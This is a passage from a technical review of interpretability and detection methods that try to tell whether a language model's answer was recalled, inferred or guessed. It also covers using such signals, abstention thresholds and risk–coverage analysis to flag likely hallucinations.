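The sorting put every error with a below-average dependence on the subject into the unassociated group. Correct answers with an equally low dependence stayed in the correct group. Any signal related to dependence on the subject will therefore separate unassociated errors from correct answers fairly well, and associated errors poorly. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this explains the attention results, and point to further experiments in which they altered the hidden states directly and also found that associated errors resemble correct answers. But attention carries information about the subject into the later hidden states, so these experiments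 are not completely independent evidence.

The sorting can't explain everything, because it did not select errors whose hidden states were misleading in general. If the states had contained a strong signal of truth separate from the subject's influence, a probe should have found it among the associated errors too. The best probe reached only 0.69. This is clearly above chance, so the states may contain some information about correctness, but the signal is too weak to judge a single answer.

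An answer can depend on the subject without being recalled. If a model answers that Kye Ji-Su is a South Korean citizen because of the name, blocking attention to the name would change the output just as it would for a stored fact. Cheang and colleagues left out questions about citizenship for this reason, but a person's name can also suggest their father's likely first name. Their "associated" group may therefore contain interpolations from names as well as false links the model learned about a person. The paper illustrates an associated error with a model saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, but its queries do not cover birthplaces.

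The study is also narrow. Both models are small by current standards, and all the answers are short facts about people. The probe at the last token used only the final layer, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) took hidden states from 60% to 85% of the way through each model in *PARALLAX* because they think the last layers mostly predict the next token. A better probe might therefore find more. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) combines the two techniques by blocking attention and measuring how a probe's prediction changes, which shows more directly what the probe relies on.

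### Right answers that the model does not give

Other researchers argue that models contain more information about the truth than they express. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge in a way that applies to both a model's internal states and its outputs, and finds that the models it tested consistently had more knowledge internally than in their outputs. In an extreme case, a model perfectly knew an answer by this definition but was very unlikely to produce it even once when sampled repeatedly. Repeated sampling would wrongly suggest that the model had never learned it.

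Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for traces of the right answer inside models that gave a wrong one. They asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, 500 questions from PopQA. They read the hidden states with the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, turning a hidden state into token scores, and applies it to earlier layers. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher in those layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

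By this test, the right answer was readable in 23% to 42% of failures. A probe trained for the same purpose found it in 27% to 31%. An identical probe trained on random labels still flagged 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from picking one of nine candidates at random. So some failures did contain a trace of the right answer, but probably a clear minority. The methods also didn't all pick out the same failures. Only 10% to 16% of failures passed under all three methods (the logit lens, the trained probe and a corrected version of the lens).

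Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state in each failure to give the right first token as much support as it typically had when the model succeeded. This made that token the top choice in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 30% to 38%. The edit worked about as well or better when the right answer had not been readable, so readable answers were not simply ones the model had almost given. Because the right answer determined the direction of the edit, the edit could also make a model produce the start of an answer it had never learned.

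A test with reworded prompts gives better evidence that a model had stored the fact. Ruscio and Thompson took questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another. They copied a hidden state from the successful prompt into the failed one and let the remaining layers run. The right first token became the top choice in 56% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 12% when the hidden state came from a successful prompt about a different question. The model evidently had information that could produce the right answer, but whether it used that information depended on the format. A wrong answer, or one that changes with the wording, can therefore come from a failure to retrieve a stored fact.

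None of this contradicts Cheang and colleagues' main finding. The readability test checks whether the right answer's token stands out, so it requires knowing that answer in advance, but a detector of false answers has to work without knowing it. A model's hidden states could contain a faint trace of "Honolulu" while it writes "Chicago", and a general probe might still fail to detect that "Chicago" is wrong.

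### Using a probe on new kinds of questions

A probe that works well on trivia may fail on other tasks. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training one version of their 52-billion-weight model to predict its success on trivia alone, and another to predict its success on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. The table gives the AUROC in each case. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems.

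| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Srey and colleagues found that newer probes still perform clearly worse when moved to a different question set, especially one with a different format, such as from short answers to multiple choice. Probes that used raw hidden states did best on familiar questions but lost much of their advantage on the new ones. Those that used simpler summaries, such as the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, lost less performance. More complex probes generally did worse than linear ones.

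They then took probes trained on short benchmark questions and tested them on much longer texts. They had models write up to 512 tokens about each of 500 subjects, such as people, books and cities, split the texts into single claims and used the probes to score each claim. On average, the better probes were competitive with methods that need five samples, including semantic entropy. The results varied a lot between models and subjects, and some were close to chance.

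Srey and colleagues also passed the finished claims through a different model and applied a probe to that model's hidden states. They suggest this could help check answers from commercial models whose weights are secret. However, this would check only the text. The second model's hidden states contain no record of how the first model produced the claim, so they can't show whether the first model recalled or guessed it.

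How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. When Kazei moved probes between three sets of factual questions without retraining them, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B failed to transfer.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some published scores for these detectors are too high because of how researchers built the tests. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detectors on six benchmarks, using up to 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. In four of the benchmarks, the prompt already contains a correct answer and a false one, and the model does not write its own. The supplied answers often differ in style, so a detector can score well by learning the style.

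The paper that introduces DRIFT, a probe that looks at how hidden states change between upper layers, also tests a control that compares only the text of the answers. On HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, the control had an AUROC of 0.98 and DRIFT had 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

The other two benchmarks use answers that models wrote freely, and their results were very different. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both scored about 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. Most detectors that do not train on labelled answers did much worse. This is some of the better evidence that supervised probes can detect false answers in realistic use, but it may still be too favourable. The text-only control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the paper's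 main results, although the paper elsewhere describes it as at chance on benchmarks of this kind.

The probes that did well on HaluBench did poorly elsewhere. In a separate transfer test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench. It scored 0.80 on HaluBench but only 0.60 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

On RAGTruth, the other benchmark with freely written answers, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. The supervised probes' failure is less surprising because RAGTruth's questions come with source documents, and an answer counts as false if it does not match them. A model can misread a document about a subject it knows well, or accurately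 copy a fact it has never stored, so a signal of whether it knows the subject would be of little use.

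## Signs in the computation that an answer was recalled, inferred or guessed

If a model uses different parts of its network to recall a person's birthplace than to infer it from the person's name, the difference might be visible in its computation. To look for this difference, researchers need examples of answers that a model reached in each way. Saynova and colleagues built PRISM to provide them.

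### How PRISM sorts answers

PRISM applies three criteria to a model's completion of a prompt:

1. **Fact completion:** the prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", and the next word has the right type. "Singapore" passes and "the" fails.
2. **Confidence:** the same word is among the model's three most likely next tokens for at least five wordings of the prompt.
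3. **No reliance on heuristics:** surface clues alone would not lead the model to the same answer.

Three filters check for surface clues. The first looks for answers that repeat part of the subject, as in "Olre Hellspirit was originally from Hell". The second asks the model where the name is common. The third replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and checks whether the answer is still likely. Saynova and colleagues also use Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model has stored facts about the subject.

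They made separate datasets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, with four kinds of example:

| Scenario | Selection rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in **the**" |
| Guess | Obscure subjects; the answer is likely for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in **Russia**" (the right answer is Berlin) |
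| Heuristic | Invented subjects; a confident answer that one filter explains | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of **Japan**" |
| Exact recall | Popular subjects; a confident, correct answer that no filter flags | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of **Singapore**" |

Saynova and colleagues say they designed this recipe to find clear examples, not to classify every answer. The filters can show that a shortcut was available, but not that the model took it. In the Lindgren example, the name filter would almost certainly flag "Sweden", so PRISM would leave Lindgren out of the recall group even if the model had stored her birthplace.

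The same caution applies to their check of CounterFact, a dataset that researchers often use to study recall. GPT-2 XL completes 1,209 of its facts correctly. The filters flagged 510 of these as likely to rest on heuristics, and 365 had subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts; 172 were in both groups. Only about 478, or 40%, had a popular subject and no detected shortcut. But 338 of the flagged facts had popular subjects, so the model may have stored many of them. A correct answer in this dataset is therefore weak evidence of recall, but the check can't establish how many of the answers were inferred.

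### Tracing where an answer comes from

Saynova and colleagues then compared the four scenarios using causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally, and record the hidden states and the probability of the answer.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, and run the prompt again. The probability usually falls, because the model has lost the information about whom or what the prompt concerns.
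3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the computation at one token and one layer to its values from the normal run.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability comes back:

share recovered = (P restored − P noisy) / (P normal − P noisy)

If the answer has a probability of 0.80 normally, 0.10 with noise and 0.45 after one restoration, the restoration recovers 0.35 of the 0.70 lost, or half. Repeating this for every token and layer maps the places that matter for the answer.

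Besides attention heads, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. For exact recall, the map peaked clearly in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues had interpreted this peak as the place where the model retrieves facts about the subject. For guesses and ordinary text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most.

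Heuristic answers had no clear peak. In a separate analysis, Saynova and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject. This lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but had little effect on heuristic answers. They think the model produces heuristic answers in the late MLPs at the last token.

An equal mixture of recall, heuristics and guesses gave nearly the same map as exact recall alone, although two-thirds of the answers were not recalled. An average over many correct answers can therefore look like recall even if most of them came from heuristics or guesses.

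Judging a single answer is harder than finding a difference between averages. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the scenario from one prompt's causal-tracing results. It was right for 73% to 78% of the examples, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. Ordinary text was the easiest to identify. For the other three scenarios, it was right 67% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 73% for the smaller Llama model.

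These scores may depend heavily on how familiar the subjects were to the model. The recall examples all have popular subjects and the heuristic examples all have invented ones, so a classifier could separate them by detecting whether the model had learned anything about the subject. PRISM has no examples of the hardest case, a familiar person whose birthplace the model infers from the name. Cheang and colleagues' results on associated hallucinations also suggest that answers based on a familiar subject can look like recall inside the model.

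### Passages that a model can complete from a pattern

Verbatim text raises a similar problem, since a model can reproduce a passage by continuing a pattern in the prompt. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for signs of this in attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They used 64-token passages from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the last 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32.

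The attention weights for one passage form a grid at each layer, much like a picture. Dentan and colleagues therefore trained convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition, to sort the grids into classes. They tried 54 sets of classes and looked for the one that the networks could learn best. The winner had three:

- **Non-memorised:** the model does not reproduce the ending.
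- **Guess:** the model reproduces the ending, and much of it is predictable from the opening, for example because it repeats the same phrases.
- **Recall:** the model reproduces the ending, and the opening does not make it predictable in this way.

"Guess" has an unusual meaning here. Completing a repetitive passage is a simple form of interpolation, and the answer may be very stable.

Dentan and colleagues scored each set of classes by its lowest F1, a measure that combines the share of a class's members that a classifier finds with the share of its selections that are correct. The three classes scored 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for an older set of four that separated passages partly by how often they appeared in the training data. Sorting into fewer classes is easier, but after an adjustment for this, the best three-class scheme still scored 83.6%, compared with 63.7% for the best four-class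 scheme.

The networks relied mostly on lower layers to identify guesses and on the last layers to identify recall. Dentan and colleagues conclude that models guess a significant proportion of the passages people can extract from them. This fits the deletion study by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, in which models could still complete some deleted website boilerplate.

But the labels come from the text rather than from a test of what the model needed to learn. Attention weights probably reflect a repeated phrase whether or not the model depends on it. So the networks may have learned to spot repetitive passages, including some that the model could not have completed without training on them.

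Dentan and colleagues also found no distinct attention pattern for passages that appear only a few times in the training data. They did not examine the MLPs, so a difference could exist there. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) still separates memorised passages with many copies from those with few.

### A direction for reasoning and memory

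When an answer requires several steps, researchers have looked for a more general sign that the model is reasoning rather than remembering. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the hidden state, h, at the last token of each question and calculated

r = average h for reasoning questions − average h for memory questions

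A new question's score is its position along the direction r. The tests covered four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The reasoning questions included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the memory questions included PopQA. For MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question required. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the scores from Llama 3 8B and 0.75 with those from Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which often require both memory and reasoning, scored near the middle.

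Hong and colleagues also steered the models by pushing hidden states along r. Pushing towards reasoning raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%. In another test, they chose 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose scores disagreed with the ratings. Moving the hidden states to the other side corrected 21% of the answers, but since all the original answers were wrong, any change in accuracy had to be an increase.

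Hong and colleagues' best evidence of a link to recall comes from changing the numbers in GSM8K problems. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on the altered problems than on the originals, as one would expect if the models had memorised some of the original answers. But this result compares two sets of problems and doesn't show that r can identify an individual memorised answer. They also leave open whether r is related to counterfactual memorisation.

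The main difficulty is that their labels describe the question, not how the model answered it. A GSM8K problem counts as reasoning even if the model has memorised the solution. Mathematics problems also differ from trivia questions in vocabulary and length. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested the effect of these differences with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. One direction separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00, but a classifier using only the words in the questions reached 0.991. In an earlier comparison that didn't match the questions for length, length alone reached 0.994.

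Nabi also compared the direction before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The two directions had a similarity of only 0.45, where 1 would mean they were identical. This is a concern for the training method in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), which calculates such a direction once and keeps it fixed, though Nabi did not test whether the change makes that method less effective.

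Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, which compares three types of reasoning. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance after they removed the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. That conclusion is too strong, because each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so removing the effects of the dataset necessarily removed the effects of the reasoning type too. This design can't distinguish reasoning from format, and the hidden states may still contain a trace of reasoning.

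Switching off parts of a model can provide stronger evidence, but it also needs suitable questions. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) disabled the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that they associated with recall. Performance fell by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the parts associated with reasoning produced roughly the reverse pattern.

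The dataset had only 30 questions of each type, so a difference of 15 percentage points would be four or five answers. One reasoning question is which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. A model could answer it by copying "Europe" from the question or by recalling where Paris is.

### Answers that appear in early layers

A memorised answer might also become likely at an earlier layer than one the model has to work out. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *MemLens* on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They applied the logit lens at the point where the answer begins to see how likely each digit was at each layer. They then trained a small network to distinguish "contaminated" problems, which they assumed the model had memorised, from "clean" ones.

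On average, one digit became dominant within the first ten layers for contaminated problems but took longer to do so for clean ones. He and colleagues found this rule too simple for individual problems, because several digits often stayed likely. The detector therefore uses the probabilities from every layer, along with measures of certainty and the changes between layers. With Qwen2.5-7B, its F1 was 95.2% using all the layers and 68.7% using only the first third.

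The table gives the percentage of contaminated problems that MemLens flagged, followed by the percentage of clean ones:

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Translated into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 / 5.6 | 63.1 / 2.2 | 20.0 / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4 / 5.6 | 56.2 / 2.6 | 64.2 / 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 / 12.8 | 63.0 / 4.1 | 46.4 / 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 / 14.8 | 93.1 / 13.1 | 78.1 / 10.1 |

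MemLens's results for the original wording are less impressive than they look, because checking whether the answer was right would separate the contaminated problems from the clean ones about as well. He et al. took the contaminated problems from older benchmarks and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They took the clean problems from benchmarks they describe as newer than the models, and the models got only 9% to 14% of those right.

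MemLens can't be relying only on correctness, though. It still flagged 63% of the contaminated problems after they were reworded, even though Qwen2.5-7B answered just 17% of them correctly. It may be responding to memorisation, to the type of problem or to both.

A fine-tuning experiment is more informative because He and colleagues controlled the training. They trained a model on clean problems and checked whether MemLens began to flag them. In the most heavily trained version, the share flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%, and the model's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 78.5%. This is good evidence that training on a problem can produce the pattern. But MemLens still missed more than half of the problems, and the model answered at least a third of all the problems correctly without MemLens flagging them.

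He and colleagues also applied MemLens to the mathematics questions in MMLU, and it flagged 94.9% of them. The model was much more accurate on the flagged questions. They interpret this as a sign that much of its success may come from recall, but the same gap would appear if the detector tended to flag questions that were easy for the model.

Other studies found signs of memorisation in different layers. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), the probability of the next token rose sharply in late layers for both memorised and other text, but was clearly higher for memorised tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a pattern linked to memorised answers in the middle layers of Qwen models, but not in the Llama and OLMo models used for comparison. A detector trained on one model may therefore fail on another.

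An answer that appears early may not be memorised. Models can sometimes solve a problem without writing any reasoning, and *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* notes that they might be recalling the solution or working it out internally.

### Finding better labels

Researchers can get more reliable labels by arranging for different sources to give different answers. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the prompt names a false capital that differs from the one the model learned in training, so the answer indicates which source the model followed. This doesn't work for separating recall from inference, because both would usually give "Sweden" for Lindgren.

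Dates can provide labels too. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which models are likely to have trained on, with passages from after January 2018. It also compares the older passages with newer ones on the same topics, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising the subject. But these labels indicate only that a model probably trained on a passage, not that it recalled the passage when answering.

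Retraining models without the relevant text gives the most trustworthy labels, and a small version of this could test all these detectors. Researchers could invent several hundred people whose names suggest a nationality and fine-tune two copies of a model on their biographies, with each copy's text stating the citizenship of a different half. If both copies answered that Kye Ji-Su is South Korean, one would have read the fact and the other would have had to infer it.

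The question, the answer and the amount of other information about the person would be the same for both copies. A detector that could reliably identify which copy was trained on the fact would therefore be picking up a trace of what the model learned. Even that would not prove recall, because that copy's answer might still be based on the name.

### Answers of mixed origin

Many answers have more than one origin. Suppose a model writes that Astrid Lindgren was born in 1907, that *Pippi Longstocking* came out in 1945, and that she was therefore 38 when the book came out. It may have recalled both years and calculated the age. In that case, neither "recalled" nor "interpolated" describes the whole answer, so it makes more sense to judge each part separately.

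Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, do this with a method called STIM. For each token in a written chain of reasoning, it works as follows:

1. Take the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that position.
2. Count how often each of them occurs in the training corpus together with some part of the context.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and those counts. A score of 1 means that the more common a token is in that context, the more likely the model was to choose it.

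STIM calculates three scores for a token. The local score uses the words immediately before the token, the mid-range score uses influential words from earlier in the answer, and the long-range score uses influential words from the question. The dominant source is the one with the highest score.

In one example, OLMo 2 13B had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". For "5", the local score was 0.81, the mid-range score 0.24 and the long-range score 0.03. The model's preferences closely matched how often words follow "appearing" in the corpus, which suggests that it had not counted properly.

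Li and colleagues tested four tasks, including word problems and capitalising book titles, and unusual versions of them, such as using numbers written in base 2. The local score was the highest of the three scores for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task and version. This doesn't establish their claim that local memorisation is the leading cause of these errors, because one of the scores will nearly always be the highest, and a language model's probabilities tend to resemble the frequencies in its training text even when it makes no mistake. A breakdown for correct tokens would show whether local patterns are especially common in errors.

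STIM was more clearly useful for finding the wrong token within a faulty step. The token with the highest score was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random. On word problems, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%. However, Li and colleagues relied on other models to identify the faulty steps and the wrong tokens. Correct steps tended to have higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary versions of the tasks, but lower scores on unusual versions.

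A single token can be too small a unit for judging where a fact came from. Once a model has written "Stock", the ending "holm" is easy to predict from common usage, so a high local score for "holm" doesn't show how the model chose the city. That judgment depends on the token that first commits the model to an answer.

Even that token can have more than one origin. If the model writes only "38", it may have recalled two years and subtracted one from the other before writing anything. The "Austin" answer in the Dallas example also came from both a two-step route and a shortcut. In such cases, a detector would have to report how much each route contributed.

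## Using these signals to flag answers that may be wrong

Most people who ask where an answer came from want to know whether to trust it, so the two questions are easy to confuse. In *Analyse des signaux de mémorisation dans les modèles de langage*, Semmar and SanJuan (2026) used 50 questions about COVID-19 to look for internal signs of memorisation in three small open models. The signs correlated with whether the answers were right, so they could help to catch errors. But the researchers could not check whether the models had memorised anything, because they did not have the training data.

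A system that flags likely errors is useful if it leads to better decisions than trusting every answer would, even if it doesn't explain the errors.

### Answer, abstain, look it up or ask a person

Whether to check an answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much trouble an error would cause, and how much time the check would take. For example, a wrong answer might cause 20 minutes of trouble, while looking it up takes one minute. If the answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, showing it unchecked loses 0.4 minutes on average, so looking it up isn't worthwhile. At 10%, the average loss is two minutes, so looking it up saves time. If only an expert can settle the question, and that takes five minutes, asking makes sense only when the chance of an error exceeds 25%.

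When the only alternative is to say "I don't know", a scoring rule can express the same trade-off. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a threshold, τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

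The system should therefore answer only if p is greater than τ. With τ at 0.85, a right answer adds 0.15 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.85, so one mistake cancels out more than five right answers.

This requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks right answers above wrong ones, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still give a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right 60% of the time.

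### Risk–coverage curves

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a detector ranks ten answers from most to least trustworthy, and the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. Different cut-offs give these results:

| Answers shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
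| First 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| First 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| All 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. A better detector keeps risk lower as coverage increases, because it ranks the wrong answers last.

A single score can hide this trade-off. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

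Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at the same coverage. One method, TruthRL, trains a model to abstain by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. Another leaves the model alone and uses a probe to withhold doubtful answers. Their own method first trains the model to answer more accurately, then applies a probe. The table gives the risk for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights:

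| Questions | Coverage | Probe on the original model | Model trained to abstain | Probe on the model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 33.3% |
| PopQA | 20% | 29.9% | 31.5% | 25.0% |

Even when the system answered only a fifth of the PopQA questions, at least a quarter of its answers were wrong. The combined method also did less well on the two other models, where its average risk was 0.3 percentage points higher than TruthRL's.

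A method can lower risk at a given coverage either by withholding more of the wrong answers or by making the model produce fewer. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a detector withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 23%. If training also corrects five of the remaining errors, the risk falls to 16%, even though the detector has not improved.

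Zhang and colleagues found that most of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. On average, 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% for semantic entropy, applied to the original model at the same coverage, but only 59.5% for average log-probability.

The threshold often fails on a new set of questions. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions, then trained a second copy of the model on 8,000 of those answers, labelled right or wrong, to judge new ones. They compared this judge with asking the original model whether its answer was true and calibrating the result. On TriviaQA, the judge had higher coverage (30.9% versus 20.2%) and lower risk (14.5% versus 23.0%). These figures combine results at two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85.

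Terven and colleagues then used the same judge on NQ-Open without recalibrating it. At a threshold of 0.85, no more than 15% of the answers shown should have been wrong, but 34% were. At 0.65, the limit was 35% and 46% were wrong. The system would have scored higher by never answering. Strict marking may explain some of this, since an answer had to match a reference exactly. A reviewer checked 150 responses and found that 40 marked wrong were right. With those labels corrected, the judge's score was still slightly negative, but no longer clearly below zero.

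The kind of question matters too. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares average log-probability with having the model check its own answer. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, at 80% coverage, switching from log-probability to self-checking reduced risk from 36.9% to 27.1% on school science questions, but only from 44.4% to 39.5% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it when checking its own answer.

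All these models are small by current standards. The best current models would presumably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the risks don't carry over to them.

### What an unflagged answer is worth

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 1,000 are wrong. Of those errors, 30% come from strong learned associations, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. A detector flags 90% of the other errors but only 10% of the ones caused by strong associations, the same rate at which it flags right answers.

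| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,000 | 900 | 8,100 |
| Associated errors | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Other errors | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| **All answers** | **10,000** | **1,560** | **8,440** |

The detector flags 1,560 answers, of which 660 are wrong and 900 are right, and it misses another 340 errors. Only 42% of the flagged answers are wrong, but they are still well worth checking, because checking 1,560 answers at random would find about 156 errors.

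An unflagged answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, down from 10% without flagging. Of the 340 errors that remain unflagged, 270 are associated errors, which resemble things the model has learned.

The 4% is also an average over very different questions. Suppose a user asks about a famous person, on a topic where 3% of the model's answers are wrong and all the errors are associated. The detector flags right and wrong answers equally often on this topic, so an unflagged answer still has a 3% chance of being wrong, the same as without the detector.

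The example understates how well a detector can catch associated errors, since Cheang and colleagues' best probe detected them somewhat better than chance. If the detector flagged 30% of them instead of 10%, 3.3% of unflagged answers would be wrong instead of 4%. But the example overstates how well a detector can catch the other errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.84 on TriviaQA for a detector that measures how concentrated a model's attention is. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, that detector would catch about 55% of all errors at a false-positive rate of 10%, whereas the detector in the example catches 66%.

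A better model can make the detector look worse. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied did not decrease as models grew larger, and the same may be true of associated errors. Suppose a new model still makes the 300 associated errors but only 200 others. The same detector now catches 210 of 500 errors, or 42% instead of 66%, and only 18% of the answers it flags are wrong. Unflagged answers are wrong 3.3% of the time, which is better than before, but only because the model improved.

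### Why a base model has to make some errors

Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training corpus is true. A model that reliably wrote only true statements could also serve as a truth detector, because it would give true statements a higher probability than false ones. The model must therefore make errors when it writes where nobody could tell true statements from false ones, as with the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice the error rate of the corresponding truth detector on an equal mix of true and false statements.

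For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, this leads to the bound based on facts that appear once. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data, and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is. It compares how often the model produces the responses to which it assigns high probability with how often those responses occur in the training data.

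If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The bound approaches 20% only with a lot of data.

We can use the facts that appear only once in the corpus to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people whose birthdays appear only once, then about a fifth of new birthday statements will probably concern people whose birthdays have not appeared at all. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. The model can only guess the missing birthdays and will nearly always be wrong, though it may still get right the ones that appeared once.

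The result holds only if each question comes up as often in use as in training and each fact has only one possible wording. The model must also be calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues expect of base models but not necessarily of post-trained ones. They argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a system that looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But such a system would be a poor model of ordinary text, and pretraining aims to produce a good one.

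The original version of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assumes that, given the training data, every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true, as Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*. This matters for interpolation because, as they prove, if the assumption holds and true statements are rare, a model that produces anything outside its training data will very probably produce falsehoods. More training data alone does not solve this.

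That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. If a model has never seen 48,317 + 26,594, the assumption makes 74,911 no more likely than any other answer, although a model that has learned to add can work it out. The theorem is therefore about guessing and does not show that interpolated answers are generally unreliable.

For a single answer, the bound provides at most a starting estimate. It gives a reason to trust a stated birthday less for an obscure person than for Albert Einstein, but it cannot identify which of the birthdays given for obscure people are wrong.

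### Why models guess instead of abstaining

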